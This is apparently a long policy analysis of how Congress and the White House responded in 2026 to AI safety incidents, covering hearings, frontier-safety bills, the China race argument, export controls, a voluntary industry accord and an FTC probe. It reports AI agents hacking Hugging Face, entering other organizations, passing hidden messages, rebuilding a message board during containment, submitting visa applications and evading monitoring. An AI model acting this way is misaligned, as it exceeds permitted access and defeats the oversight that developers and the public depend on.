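The other congressional hearings were less direct. On September 23, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, led a House hearing on AI governance before a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Miriam Vogel, chief executive of EqualAI, cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents had escalated into crises (Revell, 2026, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*). The next hearings came after the election. A House Science subcommittee scheduled one on AI's benefits, *Innovation at Work* (House Science Committee, 2026),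 for December 1. In the words of Hashim and colleagues, members "laid into" Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at a series of hearings that same week.

Two more House hearings were about cyber incidents. The House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) announced one on responding to AI-enabled attacks. A House Homeland Security subcommittee scheduled the other, on the country's readiness for a major incident, for December 10. The witness list in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* included Dragos again, but no frontier developer.

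### AI tools in Senate offices

Senators and their staff could also have learned about AI by trying it. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices had access to chatbots like ChatGPT, but the Senate had not authorized them to use the more advanced tools at the center of the safety debate.

Those tools presumably include agents as well as chatbots, and the difference matters for judging the warnings. Someone who has only asked a chatbot to summarize a memo may struggle to picture a program that works for days and hides its mistakes, while someone who has watched an agent get stuck on a simple form might be more skeptical of predictions of superintelligence. Either experience would help a staff member question a lobbyist.

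Senate offices have reason to be cautious, because they hold constituents' private records and an agent with access to their email could do real damage. But they could try agents on a separate computer with nothing sensitive on it. They would still learn little about unreleased models or about how an agent behaves when its safeguards are reduced, as they were in the summer's worst incidents.

### Secrecy and company accounts

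Private sessions can make it easier for people to speak frankly but harder to hold them to what they said. At the first of Schumer's closed-door AI forums in 2023, each participant had three minutes to speak. One person in the room, who had to remain anonymous under the forum's rules, told Fortune (2023) that there appeared to be broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems. If the executives there had endorsed independent assessment publicly, members of Congress could have quoted them in 2026, when several bills proposed it. Some senators objected at the time that executives should testify in public, and Hawley refused to attend.

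In August, the White House had shared the outlines of its framework for testing frontier models with a handful of technology companies but withheld the details from the public, LaCasse reported. Some companies therefore knew more than voters, and possibly more than Schumer, about how the government would review the models. More than two dozen advocates from left and right asked the administration to release the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. There can be good reasons to hide the specific questions in a security test, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but it is harder to see why the basic process had to be secret.

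Even open hearings depended on what companies had chosen to disclose or had let outsiders see. Andy Kim, the New Jersey Democrat who was the senior minority member at Hawley's hearing, worried with reason that many incidents might never become public. According to Stan, six research groups said in the week of Coxon's resignation that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages. Victims can't always report incidents themselves, since two of the organizations that Claude had entered learned of it only from Anthropic.

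Witnesses on September 30 proposed ways to reduce this dependence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, wanted Congress to make developers disclose incident logs to third parties, along with how much computing power they devoted to safety research. Hobbhahn wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout development. Anthropic had promised such access voluntarily, but it could still decide what to redact from the results, as it did with METR's November assessment. Senators waiting for an unfiltered account would probably have to legislate to get one.

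### Deliberation without a decision

Congress can also use more briefings to put off a vote. After the 2023 forums, Schumer joined two Republicans and another Democrat in a working group that issued a policy roadmap for committees to consider. When he asked for another briefing three years later, Congress had still not passed a federal frontier safety law.

Mike Johnson made a similar promise on September 29, after a White House meeting with AI executives. He said lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate in the days ahead", but did not commit to legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The House had already left to campaign. In the Senate that day, the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner said he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought Congress could go without acting. Ted Cruz then blocked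 Warner's request to pass a safety bill without a recorded vote, and said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

Cruz's objection to that particular procedure had some merit, because it would have skipped committee debate on a bill that did not yet have a number. Waiting also had some value, because METR's best evidence on the pace of AI research came only in November. But newer models and assessments will always be on the way, so a promise to deliberate means little unless members say what they still need to find out.

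Hawley's hearing was more closely tied to a decision. He was already planning a bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, to penalize developers whose AI agents carry out hacks, and the subcommittee used the hearing to ask how far existing law went. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that negligence and product liability claims might cover some cases, but that criminal statutes usually require proof of human intent, which is difficult to establish when an autonomous agent did the hacking. Senators could decide whether to close that gap in the law without settling the argument about extinction.

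## Deciding whether to legislate

Members of Congress who agreed about how dangerous AI was could still disagree about whether to pass a law. Josh Hawley was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction but wanted mandatory testing. Mike Johnson said that AI needed guardrails but hoped they would be voluntary for companies. Both men are Republicans, and Democrats were nearly as divided.

### Republicans

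Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wrote on September 9, the day after Jacob Coxon's post, that Congress needed a special session on AI.

Hawley wanted a vote on an existing bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to take up their plan for government testing of advanced AI. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. Hawley also presented the bill as a modest step, saying on September 15 that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Two weeks later, he argued in a Washington Post op-ed that models should have to undergo national security testing before release.

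Nathaniel Moran of Texas sounded much more cautious. Solender reported that he wrote "we need AI to flourish" and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". But his caution was about haste, and he was also a sponsor of the bill to require a kill switch, the common name for the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a model.

Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected President Trump's description of the warnings as a hoax. He wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself. Congress could then write some of the results into law. On September 29 he suggested certification, possibly similar to the international standards for quality management.

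The advantage of Tillis's approach is that Congress would adopt rules that companies had already found workable. Its weakness is that the companies would write the first draft and nothing would force Congress to turn it into law. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House that same day had this problem. It said only that turning its steps into law might "make sense" later, according to Roll Call.

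John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, had a more practical objection. He said on September 15 that he saw no proposal far enough along to get a vote, and pointed to the short work period and other priorities. He was probably right, but he also helped set those priorities. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

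Todd Young of Indiana asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio in a September 24 letter for formal discussions between the National Security Council and both AI developers and cyber experts, Gold reported. The talks might teach officials a good deal about the threats, but they would not require companies to do anything.

### Thune's case for a light touch

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had worked on AI legislation for years and had chaired the Commerce Committee, which handles much of it. On September 14 he told reporters that "Congress has a job to do" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He said that guardrails on the most advanced models made sense to him, but he urged a "light touch" because the United States was in a race with China and AI had a "huge upside".

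The next day he went further, saying that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead" (*Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*, 2026).

Thune's bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar gives a better idea of what he meant. It would apply to companies building frontier models, so it would not affect most businesses that make or use AI. The companies would have to look for serious risks, report them and plan how to deal with them, under federal oversight. Testing before release would be optional.

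Ted Cruz, who was helping with the bill, also wanted to limit the government's power over developers. He said he had blocked Mark Warner's safety bill because it gave too much authority to the Commerce Department and a new safety board, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China.

The Republican case for this kind of oversight is fairly strong. Only a few companies build the models that could cause a catastrophe, and they can afford to write reports. National defense also requires knowing whether a new model can break into a power grid, whatever officials think about the risk of extinction.

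Thune's "without in any way" is too strong, since any real duty imposes some burden. His bill keeps the burden low partly by requiring little. If testing is optional, a company can decline testing for a model it is worried about, even though that is the model the government would most want tested.

Thune told Axios on September 23 that Democrats wanted mandatory testing before release, and that Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the Commerce Department to have authority to write AI rules. Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, reported that Thune was concerned this authority could make the executive branch too powerful.

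### Johnson's move toward voluntary guardrails

Johnson's position was less clear. On September 13 he told NBC that "we have to put up some guardrails" to keep AI from running away, and that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution". On CNN the same day he said Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium". He wanted the companies to take the lead, according to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026).

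On September 14, Mike Johnson said that "we may need to do something", but added that guardrails already existed and that corporate responsibility was a big part of the answer. The next day, he said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." On September 29, hours before he joined AI executives at the White House, he told CNBC "I hope it's voluntary", as quoted in Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026). Afterward, he promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and praised the industry's statement of principles.

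Johnson moved away from legislation over about two weeks. This was partly a change of emphasis, because he had said from the start that companies should take responsibility. His offer to recall the House committed him to very little. The sponsors of several existing bills already considered them solutions, but he could decide that none of them qualified.

Thune moved slightly in the other direction. He spoke of "potential consequential risks" on September 14 and said "I do think that the threats are real" on September 23. On September 15 he had wondered aloud whether his bill would get "any traction". A week later, Klobuchar was trying to recruit Cantwell and Chris Coons of Delaware as co-sponsors. Thune had spoken privately with Trump and thought Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails. Thune had still not reintroduced the bill.

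Thune and Johnson both thought that some of the public alarm was overblown, and Thune complained of "fear mongering". Both wanted companies to do most of the safety work, and neither was willing to lose ground to China. They disagreed about whether the law should require anything. Thune's bill would make it illegal for a company to hide a serious risk, while Johnson preferred to rely on companies' promises not to do so.

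Johnson also doubted that Congress was competent to write the rules. He said the companies had "very different ideas" about guardrails, and that lawmakers were "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology. His own inexperience supported that point, since he had said on a podcast that he had never used an AI chatbot.

Legislators often regulate things they could not build, usually by setting a goal and letting an expert agency work out the details. Cantwell wanted roughly this approach, and Thune resisted it. If Congress lacks the expertise to write detailed rules and will not let an agency write them, it has to rely on the companies' own plans.

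### Democrats

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said lawmakers needed to "act urgently" and promised to make AI a priority. On September 14 he called for Congress to "slow down the pace of development" to avoid a possible catastrophe.

Jeffries had no obvious bill to match that goal. As an example of his party's work, he pointed to Lori Trahan, whose bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte would make large developers publish their safety frameworks. Publication might make developers more careful, but it would not limit how fast they develop AI. Bernie Sanders, who did want to stop the race, joined Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, in proposing to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

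"If Trump does not act, Congress must," Chuck Schumer said on September 14, according to eNCA.

Several Democrats preferred narrower duties that might attract Republican votes. Warner said he had made his bill "as pared down as possible". He started with safety because he thought a failure there could also undermine whatever Congress did about jobs, national security or legal liability for AI agents.

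Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, explained why he would not rely on voluntary promises. He asked whether anyone should trust companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" to put safety ahead of their share price. His argument applies even to sincere executives, because they still have investors, and keeping a promise made at no cost in September may later cost those investors billions.

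Cantwell opposed a light touch and wanted strong federal standards with independent testing. It was hard to get 60 votes in the Senate partly because each change that made a bill strong enough for her risked losing Republicans who shared Thune's worries about executive power.

Other Democrats were already thinking about 2027. Joe Morelle of New York told Solender that AI should be "one of our top priorities in the next Congress". This was partly because Democrats were in the minority and could not schedule a vote, but it was also a convenient campaign message. But Schatz wanted the Senate to take up AI in the lame-duck session after the election, and to come back sooner if AI caused a catastrophe.

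Greg Landsman of Ohio thought the issue was easy compared with the federal debt. "This is so straightforward," he said, because even the industry wanted regulation. But the companies disagreed about what regulation they wanted, as Johnson had pointed out, and members of Landsman's own party were divided between a pause and a reporting requirement.

If the warnings were right, a law passed by the next Congress might come too late. Dario Amodei's forecast of AI agents taking over the internet could come true as early as March 2027. The next Congress would not meet until January 2027, and even if it passed a law unusually quickly, companies would need time to comply.

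Some Democrats felt little urgency. The senior committee member who told Solender that Coxon was wrong still supported a select committee on AI, because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn the subject when that panel could do it. Lieu had pitched the idea privately, and Ruben Gallego of Arizona had proposed a bipartisan version. According to Solender's sources, Jeffries had not decided, and some members worried about losing jurisdiction to the new panel.

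### The argument about China

Both Democrats and Republicans were concerned about China. At a June hearing, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead in AI, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026). Republican leaders went further and treated the AI race with China as a reason to avoid or limit regulation.

Johnson warned against an emergency session. He also told CNN on September 13 that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

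For this to be a good argument against a law, three things have to be true:

1. The law would slow American developers.
2. Chinese developers would use the delay to catch up or pull ahead.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the danger the law was meant to reduce.

Johnson himself weakened the argument on September 15, when he said that companies could slow down if they wanted to but that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge. A voluntary slowdown by all the leading American companies would give Chinese developers as much time as an equally long one required by law. Johnson may have expected a voluntary slowdown to be shorter or easier to reverse. If not, he was objecting to compulsion much more than to China gaining ground.

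He also overlooked that the companies wanted rules because none of them could slow down alone without falling behind. A federal law could solve this problem among American companies, but not between countries.

### How large the American lead was

The available measurements mostly compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These measurements are useful for comparing the two countries because the best closed models were American and the best open-weight ones were Chinese.

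*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a broad index of abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, made a similar comparison of hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that open and closed models could handle.

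| Analysis | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General ability: China's Kimi K3.1 Pro against the best public closed models | 93 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking: China's GLM-5.3 against the best closed models | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks: open-weight models against closed ones | About 4.4 months |

The American lead in public models was therefore a matter of months. It was longer in hacking, the ability that worried many senators most.

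The gap changes with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it became available to download on November 4. The gap then grew by a day every day because Kimi's score stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1, an earlier Chinese model, had been 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that the American lead was growing.

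Mozilla also reported that the length of task open-weight models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. It was far from certain that they would continue, and Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the figures are evidence against the view that the United States had years to spare.

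The real lead may have been different, because developers in both countries could have had better unreleased models. Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The United States was already behind China in downloadable models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed the most advanced closed models by 177 days and China's Kimi by about three months. Two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models, warning that China's growing dominance threatened US economic security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The safety of the most advanced closed models is a separate problem, and leaving those models unregulated would do little to help the United States catch up in downloadable ones.

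### Whether rules would slow American developers

How much work a federal rule would create for companies depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident mostly takes staff time. Some states had already passed similar requirements, so a federal one would not be entirely new work for the largest companies.

Testing before release could shorten the American lead more. Warner's bill would have required developers to give a government board access to new models at least 45 days before release. If this had delayed every American release by the full 45 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have come out 19 days after the matching American model instead of 64.

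That would be a substantial loss for companies that sell access to their models. But the delay would not accumulate, since each model would be late by the same 45 days. Developers could also use the finished model in-house while they waited, to help build the next one. If they let the government test the model while they were running their own tests, the delay would be shorter.

A long pause would be much riskier. If Chinese developers kept improving as fast as American ones had during the autumn, an American-only pause would erase the public lead in about three months. Johnson's argument is a serious objection to the year or two of slowdown that Amodei had in mind, unless China slowed down too.

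Johnson kept attacking a moratorium, which was a poor objection to the bills that Republicans were sponsoring. Hawley, Moran, and Obernolte had not proposed one. Hawley wanted testing, Moran wanted a way to shut models down, and Obernolte wanted published frameworks.

### Whether China would use the delay

Chinese developers had shown they could follow quickly. On September 14, Trump wrote that President Xi had just announced China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI".

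This exaggerates how free Chinese companies are. Since 2023, China has required some providers of public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment. But those rules largely govern the content chatbots give the public, so they are weak evidence that China would slow down to prevent a loss of control.

The two governments' talks in the autumn gave somewhat more reason for hope. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should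 keep AI "always under human control".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America noted in November that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

This is evidence against the idea that China was indifferent to the danger, but it isn't a Chinese commitment to slow down, and governments often endorse principles they don't intend to follow. China's leaders have an obvious reason to care about human control, since a Communist Party that censors chatbots is unlikely to want AI agents that ignore its orders.

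The incident channel also gives Congress a practical reason to legislate. An American official can warn Beijing about a runaway system only after learning about it, and OpenAI was slow to realize that its own agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Without a federal duty to report such incidents, the official might learn of one from the news.

China's ability to exploit a delay also depends on computing power. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. These shares support the view that export controls on advanced chips protect the American lead better than forgoing safety rules does. Congress could tighten the controls and regulate American developers at the same time.

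But Congress could not assume that chip controls alone would provide the year or two that Amodei wanted. The United States received about seven times as much computing power as China, yet was only about three months ahead in public models. The extra computing power may matter more for running large numbers of agents than for matching a particular model's score.

### Whether losing the lead would be worse

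Johnson called the loss of the American edge a national security threat, and there is a reasonable case for that. American law does not bind developers in China. If they built the strongest models first and were no more careful than American companies, the danger of losing control would remain, and the United States would have less influence over what happened. It might also have weaker defenses against better Chinese cyberweapons.

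The usual reply is that a system nobody controls is no use to either country. A lead in AI is valuable because people can direct the systems. OpenAI's lead over its Chinese competitors did not protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's own agents, and a more capable swarm would not be safer just because an American company built it.

This reply works only if the rules would reduce the danger. A legislator therefore has to compare how much a rule lowers the chance of a disaster with how much it raises the chance of losing the lead. A duty to report incidents barely affects the lead, so it is worth having even if it makes a disaster only slightly less likely. A pause of a year or two could have a large effect on both, and nobody knows either effect well. Members could reasonably support the reporting duty and disagree about the pause.

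American rules would also do little about models that people had already downloaded, because Congress cannot recall them. Bogaart and colleagues reported that one such model, GLM-5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. It developed them by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

It could, however, help people prepare for the next one. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, browser makers, hospitals and water utilities have about that long to get ready for what the best closed models can already do. To use that time well, they need to know what those models can do, so a law requiring developers to disclose this would help.

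## Relying on the president instead of a new law

President Trump saw no need for a law requiring AI developers to disclose information or do much else. On September 14, the day Congress returned, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one. It was the third time in three days that he had rejected calls for AI safety rules, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*.

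The president's claim that the government already had plenty of power over AI companies had some basis, since in June his administration had taken two leading models offline without asking Congress.

John Thune thought Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails and attributed some of the president's pushback to "paranoia and noise around the subject", Kight reported. Thune believed Trump wanted companies, rather than Congress or the administration, to work out how to secure their systems.

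Thune was right about that preference. On September 29, Trump signed an accord under which AI companies would police themselves. It is harder to say whether he would veto a modest safety law, because Congress had not sent him one by early December.

Even if Trump's argument is right, relying on the president protects the country only while the president is strong and smart, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Someone who agreed with his whole post could still want a law in case the next president lacked those qualities.

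The government's existing instruments differ a great deal in what they can make a company do.

| Instrument | Legal basis | What a company must do | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | Laws on hacking, wire fraud and identity fraud | Answer charges after a crime | Court records |
| The June order to Anthropic | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Get a license before giving foreigners access | A leaked letter |
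| Voluntary security review | Executive order of June 2 | Nothing | The order, but not the framework (as of October 6) |
| September accord and task force | The president's authority over his own officials | Nothing | The accord and its deadlines |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Federal Trade Commission Act | Hand over documents and testify | Little beyond the fact that it exists |

### Criminal law

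Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. The order does not create a new crime, since only Congress can do that.

Prosecution is a serious threat to a thief who uses an AI agent, but it is a poor fit for loss of control because prosecutors must prove human intent, as Paul Ohm had pointed out to senators. Prosecutors also normally act after the damage is done, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

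### The June shutdown

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic now needed a license to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person" in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The public got Fable 5 back on June 30.

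In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) traced the order to a report from a single company, Amazon. Its security researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Chief executive Andy Jassy passed their findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Lutnick's letter followed about 24 hours later. As of late July it was unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also trains competing models, so its motives are hard to judge.

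Lutnick relied on the 2018 export control law and its rules on "deemed exports". Under those rules, an American engineer who shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague in Texas may have exported it to India, because the colleague now knows the design.

Letting a foreigner type questions into a model is much less clearly an export of the model, because the user gets answers while the model stays on the company's servers. Rasser cited a Harvard Law Review analysis that made this point about models hosted in the United States. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond any authority Congress had given the government.

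Lutnick's order was also surprising for this administration. Ten days earlier, Trump's June 2 executive order had specified that its section on frontier models did not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing". Lutnick didn't violate that provision, because he used a different law. But a company that had taken Trump's order as a promise not to require licenses would have been misled.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already hostile. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how the government used its models. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Rasser thought an objective observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity played a part in the shutdown, although his argument did not depend on that suspicion.

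The episode shows that the executive branch can stop a company from offering a model to the public, at least until a court intervenes. It shows much less about loss of control, because the government was apparently worried that people would misuse the models, and the order restricted who could use them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. An export order might have kept OpenAI's foreign staff away from the models, but its American staff could have continued the test.

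### The voluntary security review

The June 2 order also gave agencies 60 days to design the review that the administration introduced in August. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and defends the government's most sensitive networks, uses the order's classified hacking tests to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

If it does, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that power companies, for example, might get time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model to find them.

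This is a sensible plan for defending against hackers, but the order sets the threshold by hacking ability alone. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at deceiving its developer, or at speeding up AI research, could fall below it. The order does not call for testing anything else, though agencies may do so under the unpublished framework.

Developers can also decline to take part. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) described the government negotiating standards with the companies in early July. This was in line with the order, which told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". The companies' involvement was therefore no secret, but outsiders could not judge what the companies had gained from it without seeing the text.

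The June shutdown makes it harder to tell what "voluntary" means. A developer that submits a model might give the government evidence for another sudden order, but refusing might annoy officials who have shown that they can take its product away. The developer's decision could depend more on its relationship with the administration than on how dangerous the model is.

### The September 29 meeting

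Mike Johnson had said that he and Trump were calling AI executives to a meeting, which took place over lunch at the White House on September 29. The guests included Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, according to *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia sat next to Trump.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Musk's AI company, by then part of SpaceX) signed the accord, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amazon did not sign, although Bezos was at the lunch and Amazon's researchers had set off the June shutdown.

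The accord is under 400 words long. The companies promised "robust internal controls" over dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Each company would also work with an independent outside auditor and have a board committee review the auditor's reports.

One promise dealt directly with loss of control. According to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the companies were to make sure that their AI systems did not hack others "in unintended ways". The companies did not yet know how to guarantee this. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board while the company was trying to contain them.

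Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it set no penalty for a company that broke its promise. The company would face embarrassment and perhaps an angry president. Gold and Talcott (2026) had noted the problem of enforcement in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, before the text was released.

NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should rely so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents, because the consequences would grow as the models improved. Amodei seemed to doubt that the accord settled much. He said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

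### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on AI. Trump called it the Super Intelligence Force because he was trying to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The name does not refer to superintelligence in the usual sense.

The other members included Emil Michael, who had called Amodei a liar; Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who ran the government's personnel office. The group would report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

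A president can set up a task force like this in a day, but can give it only those powers over private companies that Congress has granted. The task force can coordinate agencies that have such powers and put pressure on companies that want government contracts or goodwill.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an incident soon prompted the task force's first "action". According to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. Two days later, Gold reported that the task force had formally adopted its charter. It had evidently started work before settling its own rules, which is quick but makes it harder for anyone to check whether it is following them.

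On December 3, Clayton, his vice chairs and the six companies set dates for carrying out the accord, which the White House published that evening. By December 31, each company was to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each was to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee.

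These dates make the accord easier to check. If a company has no auditor on January 1, reporters can ask why. But Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. The companies would also write their own internal standards, possibly a month after hiring the auditors meant to check them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

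The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

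The investigation could uncover a lot because the FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands, whereas House Democrats could only send OpenAI a list of questions. The FTC normally keeps the material it collects confidential, but the FTC Act does not let it withhold documents from congressional committees on those grounds. A committee chair could therefore also ask the FTC for the companies' incident records.

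The commission's power to act on its findings is more limited. It acts against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a company had advertised that its agents could not leave their test environment while its own logs recorded them leaving, the commission would have a natural case. But a company that had publicly warned that its agents might escape would not have deceived anyone. The commission could still call the company's conduct unfair, but it would have to show that the conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial harm to consumers. That is difficult when a test has gone wrong inside a laboratory and nobody outside has been harmed.

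Ferguson also had two potentially conflicting roles. His agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and as a vice chair of the task force he attended the December meeting where both companies agreed to voluntary deadlines. Holding both roles may have helped the government keep its message consistent, but it also gave the companies reason to wonder whether cooperating with the task force would help them in the investigation.

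### Letters from Congress

While the administration was making these arrangements, several members of Congress tried to influence them by letter. Senators made at least three requests in less than three weeks, in addition to Schumer's demand for a classified briefing.

Gold reported that Todd Young's September letter to Marco Rubio was mainly about outside attackers, who Young warned could use AI against hospitals and electric grids.

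The two Democrats who wrote in early October to ask about the industry's influence on the testing framework could not read the framework itself. Gold described their letter as part of a sustained push by Democrats for answers.

The most detailed of the three was bipartisan. On October 13, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Clayton and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, their main requests were for the government to speed up work on safety standards and expand its capacity to test models independently, with qualified private testers supplementing federal laboratories.

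Cantwell and Rounds wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or did other unexpected things. That number apparently includes very different events, from a model skipping a step in a test to one breaking into another company. It is a better argument for having enough people to sort through the records than for any particular estimate of the danger.

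The senators also asked the administration to make sure that the federal AI standards center had enough money. This was an odd request to make of the White House, because Congress decides how much agencies get, though the president can request money or shift some of it around. Cantwell and Rounds could have written to their colleagues on the Appropriations Committee.

### Executive action compared with a statute

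Speed is the best reason to rely on the president. Lutnick acted about a day after Amazon's warning, while Congress had worked on AI for years without passing a law for frontier models. If a dangerous model were about to spread across the internet, the government would need to act faster than a congressional committee can mark up a bill.

But Congress needs to pass a statute only once. The statute could authorize an official to suspend a model in an emergency, as some members were proposing, and that official could then act as fast as Lutnick did. The need for speed is therefore a much better reason for Congress to give the executive clear powers in advance than to do nothing.

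The executive can also apply existing laws to new problems. Lutnick applied a 2018 law, passed four years before ChatGPT came out, to a problem that its drafters had probably never considered. But the remedy was shaped more by what the law allowed than by what the problem required. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, and an American hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it along with everyone else. An official with powers designed for AI might have told Anthropic to fix the weakness within a week, or to switch off the riskiest features until it had.

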